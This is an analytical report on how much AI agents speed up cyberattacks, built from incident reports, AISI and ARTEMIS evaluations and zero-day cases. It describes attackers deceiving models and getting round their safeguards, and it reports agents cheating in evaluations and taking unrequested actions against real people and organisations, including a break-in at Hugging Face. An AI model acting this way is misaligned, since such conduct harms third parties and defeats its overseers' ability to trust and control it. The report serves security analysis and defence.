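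For the last interval, from first access to data theft, CrowdStrike's published highlights include a single case rather than an average. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that data began to leave within four minutes of first access. The copying may have continued for hours.

### Attacks were speeding up before agents

Discussions of attack speed also often cite dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's median fell from 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, to 11 days in 2024, then rose to 14 days in 2025. Dwell time depends on the defender as much as the attacker, and a low figure isn't always good news. Ransomware attackers lock up a victim's files and demand payment, so they have a reason to announce themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that victims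 learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44 percent of ransomware cases. An attacker who finishes sooner therefore shortens the dwell time.

Some criminal groups break in and then pass the access to another group. The median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, making hand-offs over 1,000 times faster. Mandiant attributes this to closer cooperation between the groups. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets but now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The second group can then start whenever it likes, so the 22-second median doesn't show that its attack is fast. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of the 2025 investigations, up from 4 percent in 2022.

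The hand-off figure fell further than anything measured for agents, and the main explanation is a change in how criminals do business. Faster attacks are therefore not necessarily the result of AI.

The two companies differ on how much AI contributed to the wider trend. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. CrowdStrike announced its breakout figure under the headline that AI "accelerates adversaries", and also reported an 89 percent rise in attacks that used AI. But AI use and attack speed could both have risen without AI causing much of the increase in speed. Separate breakout times for attackers who used AI and those who didn't would help show how much it contributed.

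Attacks were already getting faster, so figures from a few years ago are a poor baseline for judging how much agents speed them up. If breakout speed rose by another 65 percent in 2026, the average breakout time would fall to about 18 minutes, and an agent that took 18 minutes would only match the trend.

### What investigators timed

The published times for attacks with agents or other AI assistance cover very different stretches of work.

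| Case | Reported time | What happened in that time | Does it cover reconnaissance to exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ARTEX intrusions | Under three hours | From initial targeting to privileged access | Yes, and a little beyond |
| Google's credential-theft case | Under six hours | Planning, building the framework, scanning and stealing credentials | Yes, but for many victims together |
| Taiwan | Four days | The whole campaign, including data theft and new targets | Yes, but with no separate time for it |
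| Sysdig's case of May 2026 | Under an hour | From break-in to stolen database | No |
| AI-assisted cloud intrusion | Under 72 hours | From a developer's machine to full control of the cloud | No |
| JADEPUFFER | 31 seconds | The repair of one failed step | No |
| VAPOR PANDA | 11 days | Attacks on more than 200 organisations | No separate time for any target |

The first row, on ARTEX, is the closest to what people usually want to know. ARTEX's developer released the penetration-testing platform as open-source software in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions reached privileged access, roughly the powers of an administrator, in under three hours, so the attackers must have first broken in sooner than that.

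However, the word "some" suggests that these were the faster attacks, and the FBI gives no typical time. Comparing them with an average human intrusion would be misleading, because people's fastest attacks are also far quicker than their average. In CrowdStrike's data, the fastest breakout was more than 60 times as fast as the average.

Google's credential-theft case covers more of an attack but is harder to interpret. A criminal, probably motivated by money, used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign from a victim's cloud systems. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed problems without him, and the campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The opening lines of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* include the break-in to those cloud systems in the six hours. Riley (2026),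 in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, puts the break-in before the building of the framework, which leaves open whether the six hours include it.

The six hours may also leave out some preparation. The agents followed ready-made playbooks, and if the attacker had written these for an earlier job, the whole effort took longer than reported. The time spent on each victim, however, could have been very short. Neither account gives the number of organisations affected, and the number of credentials is a poor guide to it, because one badly protected database can hold thousands.

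Nobody has published the time of the first break-in in the Taiwan case, so the four days are only an upper limit on how long the agents took to get in. They could have taken a small fraction of that time.

Sysdig's case covers the steps after reconnaissance and exploitation. The security company documented an intrusion in May 2026 through a Marimo notebook, the same product that knaithe attacked by hand. According to AI CERTs, a certification company that retells Sysdig's findings, the agent stole cloud credentials, moved to another system and copied a database within an hour of the break-in. It also sent its traffic through 11 network addresses within 22 seconds, which is too fast for a person typing but possible for an ordinary script.

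An hour for the whole sequence is quick, but a well-prepared criminal could probably match it without an agent. Criminals in CrowdStrike's 2025 data took an average of only 29 minutes to reach a second system, and one intruder was copying data after four minutes. AI CERTs compares the hour with traditional intrusions that took days, which overstates the agent's advantage.

The 72-hour case also begins with the attackers inside, and it looks slow by comparison. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to automate stealing credentials on their way to full control of a company's cloud. Using language models doesn't always shorten an attack to minutes, though this company may have been harder to attack than Sysdig's victim.

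An attacker called JADEPUFFER broke into an AI application through a known flaw and then held a database to ransom. Tenable, citing Sysdig, reports that when one step failed, the attacker's agent worked out that a piece of software was missing and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds. A person might have needed ten minutes to do the same.

This is good evidence that agents fix some errors very quickly, but it covers only one step. If an intrusion involved 20 such failures, the agent would spend about ten minutes on repairs, at 31 seconds each, and the person over three hours. That would be a real but modest saving for an attack that takes a week, and only if the agent's repairs worked.

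The VAPOR PANDA case shows a gain in how many organisations one operator can attack. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's account of this group, which CrowdStrike links to China. In the 11 days from 17 October, one operator used ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, or about 18 a day.

The operator got through 18 organisations a day, but this doesn't mean that each attack took little more than an hour, because the agents worked in parallel. If they were attacking 50 organisations at any one time, each attack could have lasted nearly three days on average. An operator can therefore attack far more organisations without attacking any of them faster.

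### Claims that days became minutes

Some writers nevertheless say that agents do days of work in hours or minutes. Security Arsenal's *Autonomous AI Agent Credential Harvesting Campaign* (2026), for example, says that Google's six-hour campaign would have taken a human crew "days of scripting, proxy rotation, target list management, and manual pivoting". That estimate may well be right, but nobody timed a human crew, and the company doesn't explain where the estimate comes from. Unit 42's claim that an agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes has the same weakness.

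The closest thing to a human baseline for a real attack is Jacob Klein's estimate that GTG-1002's work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. Klein had seen what the agents did, so the estimate is informed, but it doesn't cover how long the team would have needed. Ten people might have finished as quickly as one operator with agents, at a much higher cost.

A fair baseline would measure how long people with attackers' usual tools take to reach the same goal against the same target. The tools matter because human attackers already automate much of their reconnaissance, for example with scanners that can check thousands of systems unattended. An agent looks hundreds of times faster than someone who types every request by hand, but hardly anyone attacks that way.

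The choice of end point matters when comparing speeds, because agents do work that people would sensibly skip. Suppose an agent reads all 5,000 pages of a shipping company's technical documentation in an hour. At three minutes a page, a person would need 250 hours, which makes the agent 250 times faster. But an experienced attacker would have searched for the pages about logins and read 20 of them, which also takes an hour. If both find the same weakness, the agent saved no time. If the weakness was on a page the person would never have opened, the agent's advantage was thoroughness rather than speed.

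A speedup can also be overstated if the agent misses something. An agent that surveys a network in ten minutes but misses the one exposed system has not done the same work as a person who took two days and found it. Reports of speedups rarely include what the agent missed, perhaps because investigators would have to repeat the survey to find out.

### Why speeding up one stage does less than it seems

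Even a well-measured speedup in reconnaissance would not apply to the whole attack. In a hypothetical 100-hour intrusion, the attackers spend 40 hours on reconnaissance, 30 preparing to exploit a weakness and 10 gaining access. For the other 20 hours, the operation waits for a person to make decisions.

| Change | Reconnaissance | Preparing exploitation | Gaining access | Waiting for people | Total hours | Overall gain |
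|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 100 | None |
| Reconnaissance 20 times faster | 2 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 62 | 1.6 times |
| All three technical stages 10 times faster | 4 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 times |
| Technical stages take no time at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 times |
| Technical stages 10 times faster, waits cut to 2 hours | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 times |
| Technical stages 10 times faster, no waits | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 12.5 times |

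An agent that does reconnaissance 20 times faster saves 38 hours, but the attack still takes 62. Making all three technical stages ten times faster brings it down to 28 hours, 20 of which are waiting. Even infinitely fast agents could make this attack at most five times faster, because they would not shorten the waiting. With the technical stages ten times faster, the attackers would also have to cut the waits to about two hours to make the whole attack ten times faster.

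Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If the stages that take a share *p* of the original time become *s* times faster and the rest stay the same, the whole intrusion becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here the technical stages take 80 percent of the time, so a tenfold speedup in those stages makes the whole intrusion 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster.

The real split between work and waiting is unknown, and the overall speedup depends heavily on it. If the technical stages ran ten times faster with no change in autonomy, the original 100-hour intrusion would be about 8.5 times faster if two of those hours were waiting, but only about 1.8 times faster if 50 were.

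GTG-1002 gives some idea of how the waits arise. Its operators could review a break-in in two to ten minutes, but they mostly worked from nine to six. If an agent finished its reconnaissance at seven in the evening, the attack could have waited 14 hours for two minutes of human work, or the whole weekend if it was a Friday. The share of the work that people do is therefore a poor guide to how much they slow an attack.

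Faster agents can also lengthen the wait for human decisions, because they reach each decision sooner and one operator may be handling many targets. At Anthropic's estimate of four to six critical decisions per campaign, VAPOR PANDA's 18 organisations a day would have required roughly 73 to 109 decisions daily, or two and a half to 18 hours of work at two to ten minutes each. An operator could easily manage the lower figure, but nobody could keep up the higher one for 11 days. Most of the attacks may have failed before they needed a decision. Otherwise, the operator must have decided quickly or left more to the agents than GTG-1002 did.

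An attacker can remove the waits by approving moves in advance, as exploit_agent's operator apparently did, but then nobody catches a bad decision before the agents act on it. Hiring people to watch around the clock would also cut the waits, without making the agents more autonomous, but it would use up the skilled labour that agents were supposed to save.

### The defender's clock

How much an attacker gains from speed also depends on when somebody would have stopped the attack. Tenable argues that agents shrink the defender's window "to near zero", because response plans traditionally assume minutes to hours between an attacker's actions. Its evidence is JADEPUFFER's 31-second repair. The FBI is also worried about how quickly attackers can take control of networks with tools like ARTEX, and its 90-day Countershift campaign addresses this (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses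 on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*).

But many victims notice an intrusion too late to have used a window that short. In half of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the intruder had been inside for 14 days or more before anyone noticed. Victims first found the evidence themselves in 52 percent of investigations, up from 43 percent in 2024. In the other 48 percent, they learned of the intrusion from an outsider or from the attacker.

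Suppose an intruder needs 30 hours inside a furniture company's network to find and copy its customer records, and an agent cuts this to three. The agent changes the outcome only if the company takes between three and 30 hours to notice the intruder and shut them out. If it takes an hour, it keeps the records despite the agent's speed, and if it takes two weeks, it would have lost them anyway.

The organisations with the most to lose from faster attacks may therefore be those with fairly good security, such as a company whose staff check the alerts every morning. That routine would stop many human intruders, but an agent that gets in at midnight could finish before anyone sees the alerts. Agents also harm companies with poor security, but mainly because they can attack more of them.

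The effect on defenders also depends on which stage gets faster. Detection time is usually counted from the break-in, so cutting reconnaissance from 40 hours to two gives the defender no less time to find an intruder who is already inside. Faster reconnaissance and exploitation matter more when a company is trying to patch a flaw before attackers use it. A company that installs updates within three days is fairly safe from attackers who need a week to write an exploit and find the company, but not from attackers who need a day. October's PHP exploits appeared within days of the patches, though most were useless.

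Speed also matters less to spies than to criminals. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage was 122 days. A group that intends to read a ministry's email for four months gains little by getting in a few days sooner, and it has a lot to lose if rushing exposes it. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that criminals in particular would gravitate to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

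### Speed against stealth

Moving fast can make an attacker easier to detect. Otto reports that Google explained the noisy traces in its November case by saying that the tools "trade stealth for speed". The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists signs that defenders can look for, including very fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that have just failed, bursts of network traffic and new accounts created within seconds. ("Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for AI here, and the models it lists for ARTEX are ordinary ones such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.)

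Several of these signs come directly from what makes agents fast. JADEPUFFER's quick repair saved the attacker time, but a failed request followed half a minute later by a corrected one is also the sort of pattern the FBI describes. A person who took ten minutes to work out the problem would be harder to tell apart from an ordinary user.

Noise helps defenders stop an attack only if a person or system reacts to it in time. A system that automatically blocks an account after a burst of strange requests could stop a fast agent sooner than it would stop a slower human attacker. If nobody looks at the records for two weeks, the traces will mainly help investigators reconstruct what the attacker took.

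Fast attacks aren't always easy to notice. In Google's six-hour case, Riley notes that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the addresses of the organisation whose cloud the attacker had taken over. VAPOR PANDA's agents could attack a large number of organisations, but Trent says they deliberately avoided machines that ran security software designed to spot intruders.

That caution may limit the speed of a single attack, since an agent that avoids the best-protected machines sometimes has to take a longer route. The delay matters less to an operator with 200 targets than to a person working by hand, who can't do much else while waiting. Caution may still require more computing. In one of the VAPOR PANDA intrusions, the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for planning alone, though it isn't clear how much of that planning was about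 staying hidden.

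## What do controlled tests show about speed and completion?

In controlled tests, the strongest models now complete long attacks on undefended networks in more than half of attempts. The tests provide less evidence about speed, because researchers usually record whether an agent finished and how much computing it used, not how many hours it took. When agents and professionals attacked the same live network for the same time, the best agent found only slightly more than the average professional.

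Controlled tests can answer questions that real incidents can't, because researchers know where the agent started, what it could have found and what people did while it ran. They can also repeat the same attack to see how often it fails, and sometimes give human testers the same target. But test networks are usually easier to attack than real ones, especially because nobody is defending them.

### Simulated company networks

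The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In each one, experts plant weaknesses that form a path from first entry to a final goal. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

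AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them seems to have completed either of the two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed at least one of them in spring 2026. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of that model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

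By July, the two best American models had completed The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeded seven times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

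Because errors compound across steps, a small gain in reliability on each step can greatly increase the completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising a model's success rate on each step from about 93 percent to about 98 percent would increase the share of attempts it finishes from one in ten to six in ten.

These results show that agents can do a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, but they don't show that agents do it faster. AISI reports how many tokens the models used, up to a limit of 100 million per attempt, but not how long they ran. The 20 hours is an estimate, since AISI doesn't report timing an expert on the range.

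AISI has better data on how long people take to do its shorter tasks, which each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. It timed experts on over a third of these tasks and estimated the rest. In February 2026, it calculated that the length of task that models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the tests were no longer hard enough to show the model's limits.

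AISI achieved these results with only 2.5 million tokens per task. On the ranges, it found no point at which more computing stopped helping. Real attackers may use far more tokens. Planning in one VAPOR PANDA intrusion used 1.4 billion, 14 times the limit for a whole attempt at a range, although the two counts may not cover the same things.

### Breaking into a single server

AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained first access. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), from Fudan University and other institutions, tested the stage before that in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*. They gave 19 models a server's network address and asked them to take control of the server. The researchers built 300 servers, each with one vulnerable program. Half also had one program with no known flaws, and the other half had three, so the agent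 had to work out which to attack.

Success rates ranged from 10.7 to 69.3 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 69.3 percent on the simpler servers and 68.7 percent on those with extra programs, and Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The extra programs made little difference, but four programs on one machine is a very small search compared with the 25,209 systems on the agent's list in the Unit 42 case.

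The researchers stopped each attempt after about 40 minutes or 40 steps, so a successful break-in took no more than about 40 minutes. But they didn't time any people. The flaws were public, and the agents had a standard collection of ready-made attacks, so a skilled person who recognised the flaw might have been just as quick.

Each model had three tries at each server, and the researchers counted one success as beating it. Gemini's success rate per try could therefore be anywhere from 23 percent, if it succeeded once on each server it beat, to 69 percent, if it succeeded all three times. The 300 servers also contained only 30 different flaws, so the results are closer to a test of 30 problems than of 300.

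Luo and colleagues attribute 46 percent of the agents' failures to tools that could not identify the target program or had no attack for its flaw, and another 42 percent to models misusing their tools. An attacker would probably do better with better tools, or with a model newer than those in the study, the latest of which date from December 2025.

### A cloud attack from one instruction

Unit 42 used its own framework, Zealot, to test a whole attack. It set up an isolated Google Cloud environment with deliberate weaknesses and gave Zealot a single instruction, to steal sensitive data from a database. A supervising agent directed three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud systems. They found a vulnerable application, stole a credential, gave themselves more access and copied the data out.

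daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, a summary of press coverage, reports that Zealot took two to three minutes from first access to the theft. This is very fast, but CrowdStrike saw data start to leave a real victim's network within four minutes of first access.

The two to three minutes also exclude reconnaissance, where Zealot seems to have wasted the most time. Its network agent often thoroughly examined "interesting" addresses that a person could see at once were irrelevant. In several cases, the agents got stuck in a loop until somebody intervened, so at most some of the runs were fully autonomous. Unit 42 doesn't report how many runs it made or how many succeeded.

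Unit 42 concludes that tools like Zealot exploit such weaknesses "faster and more consistently than a human attacker would", but no person attacked the same environment for comparison. The claim about speed is plausible. Zealot isn't obviously more consistent, though, because it sometimes gets stuck in a loop and needs help to get out.

### Agents and professionals on the same network

The best comparison with people is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked ten professionals to look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They then gave the same task to several AI agents, including two versions of their own framework, ARTEMIS. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only ARTEMIS's first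 ten hours.

| | Valid findings | False findings | Cost per hour | Overall rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 2 | $59 | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 5 | $18 | 7th |
| Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) with GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | Not reported | 11th |
| Average professional | 6.9 | 0.2 | About $60 | 1st to 13th |

The better version of ARTEMIS found in ten hours what the average professional would have found in about 13 hours, at nearly the same hourly cost. This gain is small, particularly because ARTEMIS had almost three agents working at once on average. Two of the professionals found 13 valid vulnerabilities each, more than ARTEMIS or any other AI agent.

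The study's abstract reports an 82 percent valid rate for ARTEMIS and a cost of $18 an hour for "certain" versions, but these figures describe different versions. Only 55 percent of the $18 version's findings were valid. It was still cheaper per valid finding, at about $30, than the 82 percent version at about $66 or the average professional at $87. These costs leave out the time someone must spend sorting the results. If rejecting each false finding took an hour of a professional's time, both versions of ARTEMIS would cost about $80 per valid finding.

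Codex stopped in under 20 minutes with four valid findings, a much faster rate than anyone else's. But Codex and similar frameworks mostly reported simple problems that scanning software can find. An attacker who needs only one easy way in might prefer that to a ten-hour search. For anything harder, the short running time mainly shows that Codex stopped too early.

The agents and the professionals also missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw on a Windows machine with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS had trouble using the interface, reported some minor faults and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals could, because its login page would not open in their browsers. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints, it found all four of the missed vulnerabilities they tested, so its main difficulty was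 finding where to look.

ARTEMIS used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its result is already old. Agents with current models would probably do much better, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with them. The closest test may be one AISI ran on its own research platform, a real system with no planted attack path. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

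Two other studies from 2026 provide less evidence on this question. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, from the research organisation RAND, reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. The trial measures how much AI helps less skilled people, not how well an agent does alone. *Big Enough to Break Out* compares an older system that needed a human operator with a newer autonomous one, but the two use different models as well as different software, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

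In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde and Mendes (2026) propose that future tests count confirmed vulnerabilities over repeated runs on complex targets. Most current tests set a single fixed goal instead. The change would make results more like those of the ARTEMIS trial, and repeated runs would show how much of an agent's score was luck.

### Fast agents that often fail

Completion matters for speed because an attacker usually has to try again after a failure. If a person can complete an attack in 20 hours and an agent can attempt it in two, the agent is ten times faster only when its first attempt succeeds, and each failed attempt reduces that gain.

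| Share of attempts completed | Agent hours per completed attack | Gain over the person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | None |
| 30% | 6.7 | 3 times |
| 60% | 3.3 | 6 times |
| 70% | 2.9 | 7 times |

The completion rates come from AISI's tests on The Last Ones, but the two-hour figure is invented. The table also assumes that the person always succeeds and that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.

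Running several copies at once can make up for a low completion rate. Ten copies of an agent that finishes one time in ten have a 65 percent chance of at least one success within the first two hours. But this works only if failures are mostly due to chance, not if every copy gets stuck at the same step.

Failures set an attacker back more on a defended network. If each failed attempt carries a 30 percent chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, an agent that completes 10 percent of its attempts will eventually succeed only 27 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for an agent that completes 60 percent. Against such targets, a more reliable agent may be more useful to an attacker than a faster one.

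Completion rates can also understate the danger. In a test with one final goal, an attack that stops at step 28 counts as a failure, even though it may already have exposed many passwords.

### What the tests leave out

| Difference from a real attack | Where it applies | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops the agent | AISI's ranges, Luo and colleagues; in the ARTEMIS trial, IT staff let through actions they would normally have blocked | Too high, and agents look faster because they needn't hide |
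| Noise carries no penalty | AISI's ranges | Too high, especially for agents that try many things |
| The agent starts with access | AISI's ranges | Too high as an estimate for a whole attack |
| Somebody has made sure there is a way in | AISI's ranges, Luo and colleagues, Zealot | Too high |
| The flaws are public and the software is common | Luo and colleagues | Too high for unfamiliar systems |
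| Company safeguards are off | American models in the AISI and CAISI tests | Too high for attackers who use the public versions |
| Computing or time is limited | AISI, Luo and colleagues, ARTEMIS | Too low |
| The framework is simple | AISI's shorter tasks, Luo and colleagues | Too low |

The lack of defenders in controlled tests probably matters most. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, provides evidence of this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 percent of simulated network attacks, compared with 94 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In vulnerability research and exploitation, the score rose from 85 to 100 percent. But the models' scores for evading detection, which a test without defenders would not measure, were nearly the same, at 52 percent for Astra and 51 percent for Sol.

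Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra had more success in OpenAI's own expert-led tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra took 29 hours to break through a browser's protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack after the testers discovered that their version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. It successfully attacked a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The results may differ because the targets were different or because OpenAI's experts guided the work. OpenAI's times are among the few published for hard tasks, but they don't show a speedup because there is no human time for the same work.

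Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may be false if testers don't read the records closely. In another AISI test, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test, which nobody had asked them to do. The agent that broke into Hugging Face also did something nobody had asked for. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in that break-in. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since moved its tests of such models into isolated environments with restricted network access.

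### How quickly scores have changed

Test results go out of date within months. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a jump in scores during 2025, when models began to solve specific, well-defined challenges that they previously could not. Incalmo, a framework that Carnegie Mellon researchers built to attack networks of many machines, also dates from 2025. Lin and colleagues included it in the ARTEMIS trial, where it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing, which they attributed to its rigid plan of tasks. A year later, general-purpose models could finish a 32-step attack in a fairly simple setup.

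The trend is the same on AISI's hardest short tasks. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of them and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, suggest that progress has been less even since then. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview but far above Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. Scores near the maximum may hide some of the improvement.

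Most customers can't get the performance shown in the strongest results. Claude Fable 5, for example, switches to the weaker Opus 4.8 when its safeguards detect cyber work, so an attacker who can't get past the safeguards would get roughly the performance of Opus 4.8.

### Models that anyone can download

Attackers can avoid these safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company being able to monitor their use or ban their accounts.

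Open-weight models are several months behind closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best one it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on its ranges. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI used different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

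The estimate also depends on whether one counts the first success or reliable success. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in July, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it succeeded in only one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights. In a separate test of exploit development with 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was gaining the ability to run its own code on the target. The leading closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

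If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, they would match Mythos Preview's April abilities by October or November 2026. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat jumps as large as Mythos Preview's.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The low price helps an attacker who can profit from many easy targets, but it doesn't help much on a long attack that the model never completes.

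An attacker may not need a model that can complete all 32 steps of the test. The operators in Taiwan used open-source models at the start of July, when the best open-source model for hacking was probably GLM-5.2. It completed only 11 of the steps on average. Whichever models the operators used, their agents still got in, mostly through weak passwords.

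## Do the agents find new vulnerabilities or reuse known weaknesses?

In the best-documented attacks, agents have relied on familiar weaknesses that the victims had not fixed. But at least one criminal group has probably used AI to find a zero-day, and attackers now use AI to write new exploits for flaws that vendors have already patched.

Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents used in the Taiwan intrusion had "invented nothing new." He was describing a single attack, and his claim could mean three different things if applied to agents in general.

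| Version of the claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|
| No new kind of weakness | An agent gets in through a type of flaw that nobody had described before |
| No zero-day | An agent exploits a particular flaw before the vendor has learned of it or fixed it |
| No new exploit | An agent writes working attack code for a known flaw instead of using code that someone else published |

Suppose a parking app lets any customer open other customers' receipts. Programmers have made this kind of mistake for decades, so an agent that exploited it would be using a known kind of weakness. The flaw would still be a zero-day if the app's maker didn't know about it. If the maker had released a patch that some car parks hadn't installed, the flaw would be an n-day, but an agent that worked out the attack for itself would have written a new exploit.

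### What the agents used in Taiwan

The July attack on Taiwan's government fits all three versions fairly well. The agents got in through exposed interfaces, faulty login checks and predictable passwords. Tenable reports that the agents looked up attack techniques in public databases during the attack.

Their automated review of the national login system's sample code found at least one weakness of a familiar kind but no confirmed exploit. They got in through flaws on the government's servers that standard testing from the outside could find.

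The failed review is only weak evidence that agents can't find zero-days. Sample code shows developers how to connect to a system, but the system's own code runs on servers where outsiders can't read it, so even an excellent reviewer might have found nothing useful in the samples. The agents also had little need for a zero-day, since guessed passwords worked.

Whether the attack involved a zero-day depends partly on how the term is defined. Presumably nobody responsible for the government's login checks knew that they were faulty, which is close to the literal meaning of "zero-day". But security researchers usually reserve the term for flaws in products that many organisations use. An agent that finds a fault in one ministry's website has found something new, but it may be useless anywhere else.

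Tenable considers the methods familiar and says the changes were in speed, the number of things the agents did at once and how far they directed themselves. The evidence for the change in speed is weaker than for the other two, because nobody has published how long the same attack would take humans. Tenable does describe the way the attackers got around their own models' safeguards as novel. However, this technique did not exploit a weakness in the victims' systems, and in 2025 GTG-1002 had already deceived Claude about the purpose of its work.

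Human attackers reuse old weaknesses too. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), co-written with agencies from several other countries, lists eight flaws with catalogue numbers from 2014 to 2023. The attackers it describes combined automated scanners with manual hacking. If government-linked groups can still get in through years-old flaws, an agent's use of such flaws doesn't prove that it is incapable of more sophisticated attacks.

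### The zero-day that Google found in May

The best evidence against a general rule that agents reuse known weaknesses is in the May 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group. Prominent cybercriminals were planning together to attack many organisations at once, and one of their exploits used a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

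Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, although it doesn't think they used its own Gemini. The script contained many explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but they don't show that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google's argument about the discovery depends more on the type of mistake. The tool's developer had added an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have. Traditional scanning tools look mainly for crashes and dangerous inputs, so they tend to miss code that runs correctly but defeats its purpose. Language models are better at noticing such contradictions. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but careful human reviewers find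 mistakes like this too.

It is also unclear how much the model did by itself. Google writes that the model supported the work, which could mean anything from an agent searching the code unattended to a chatbot answering a skilled person's questions. The case is therefore stronger evidence that criminals can find zero-days with AI than that agents can find them alone.

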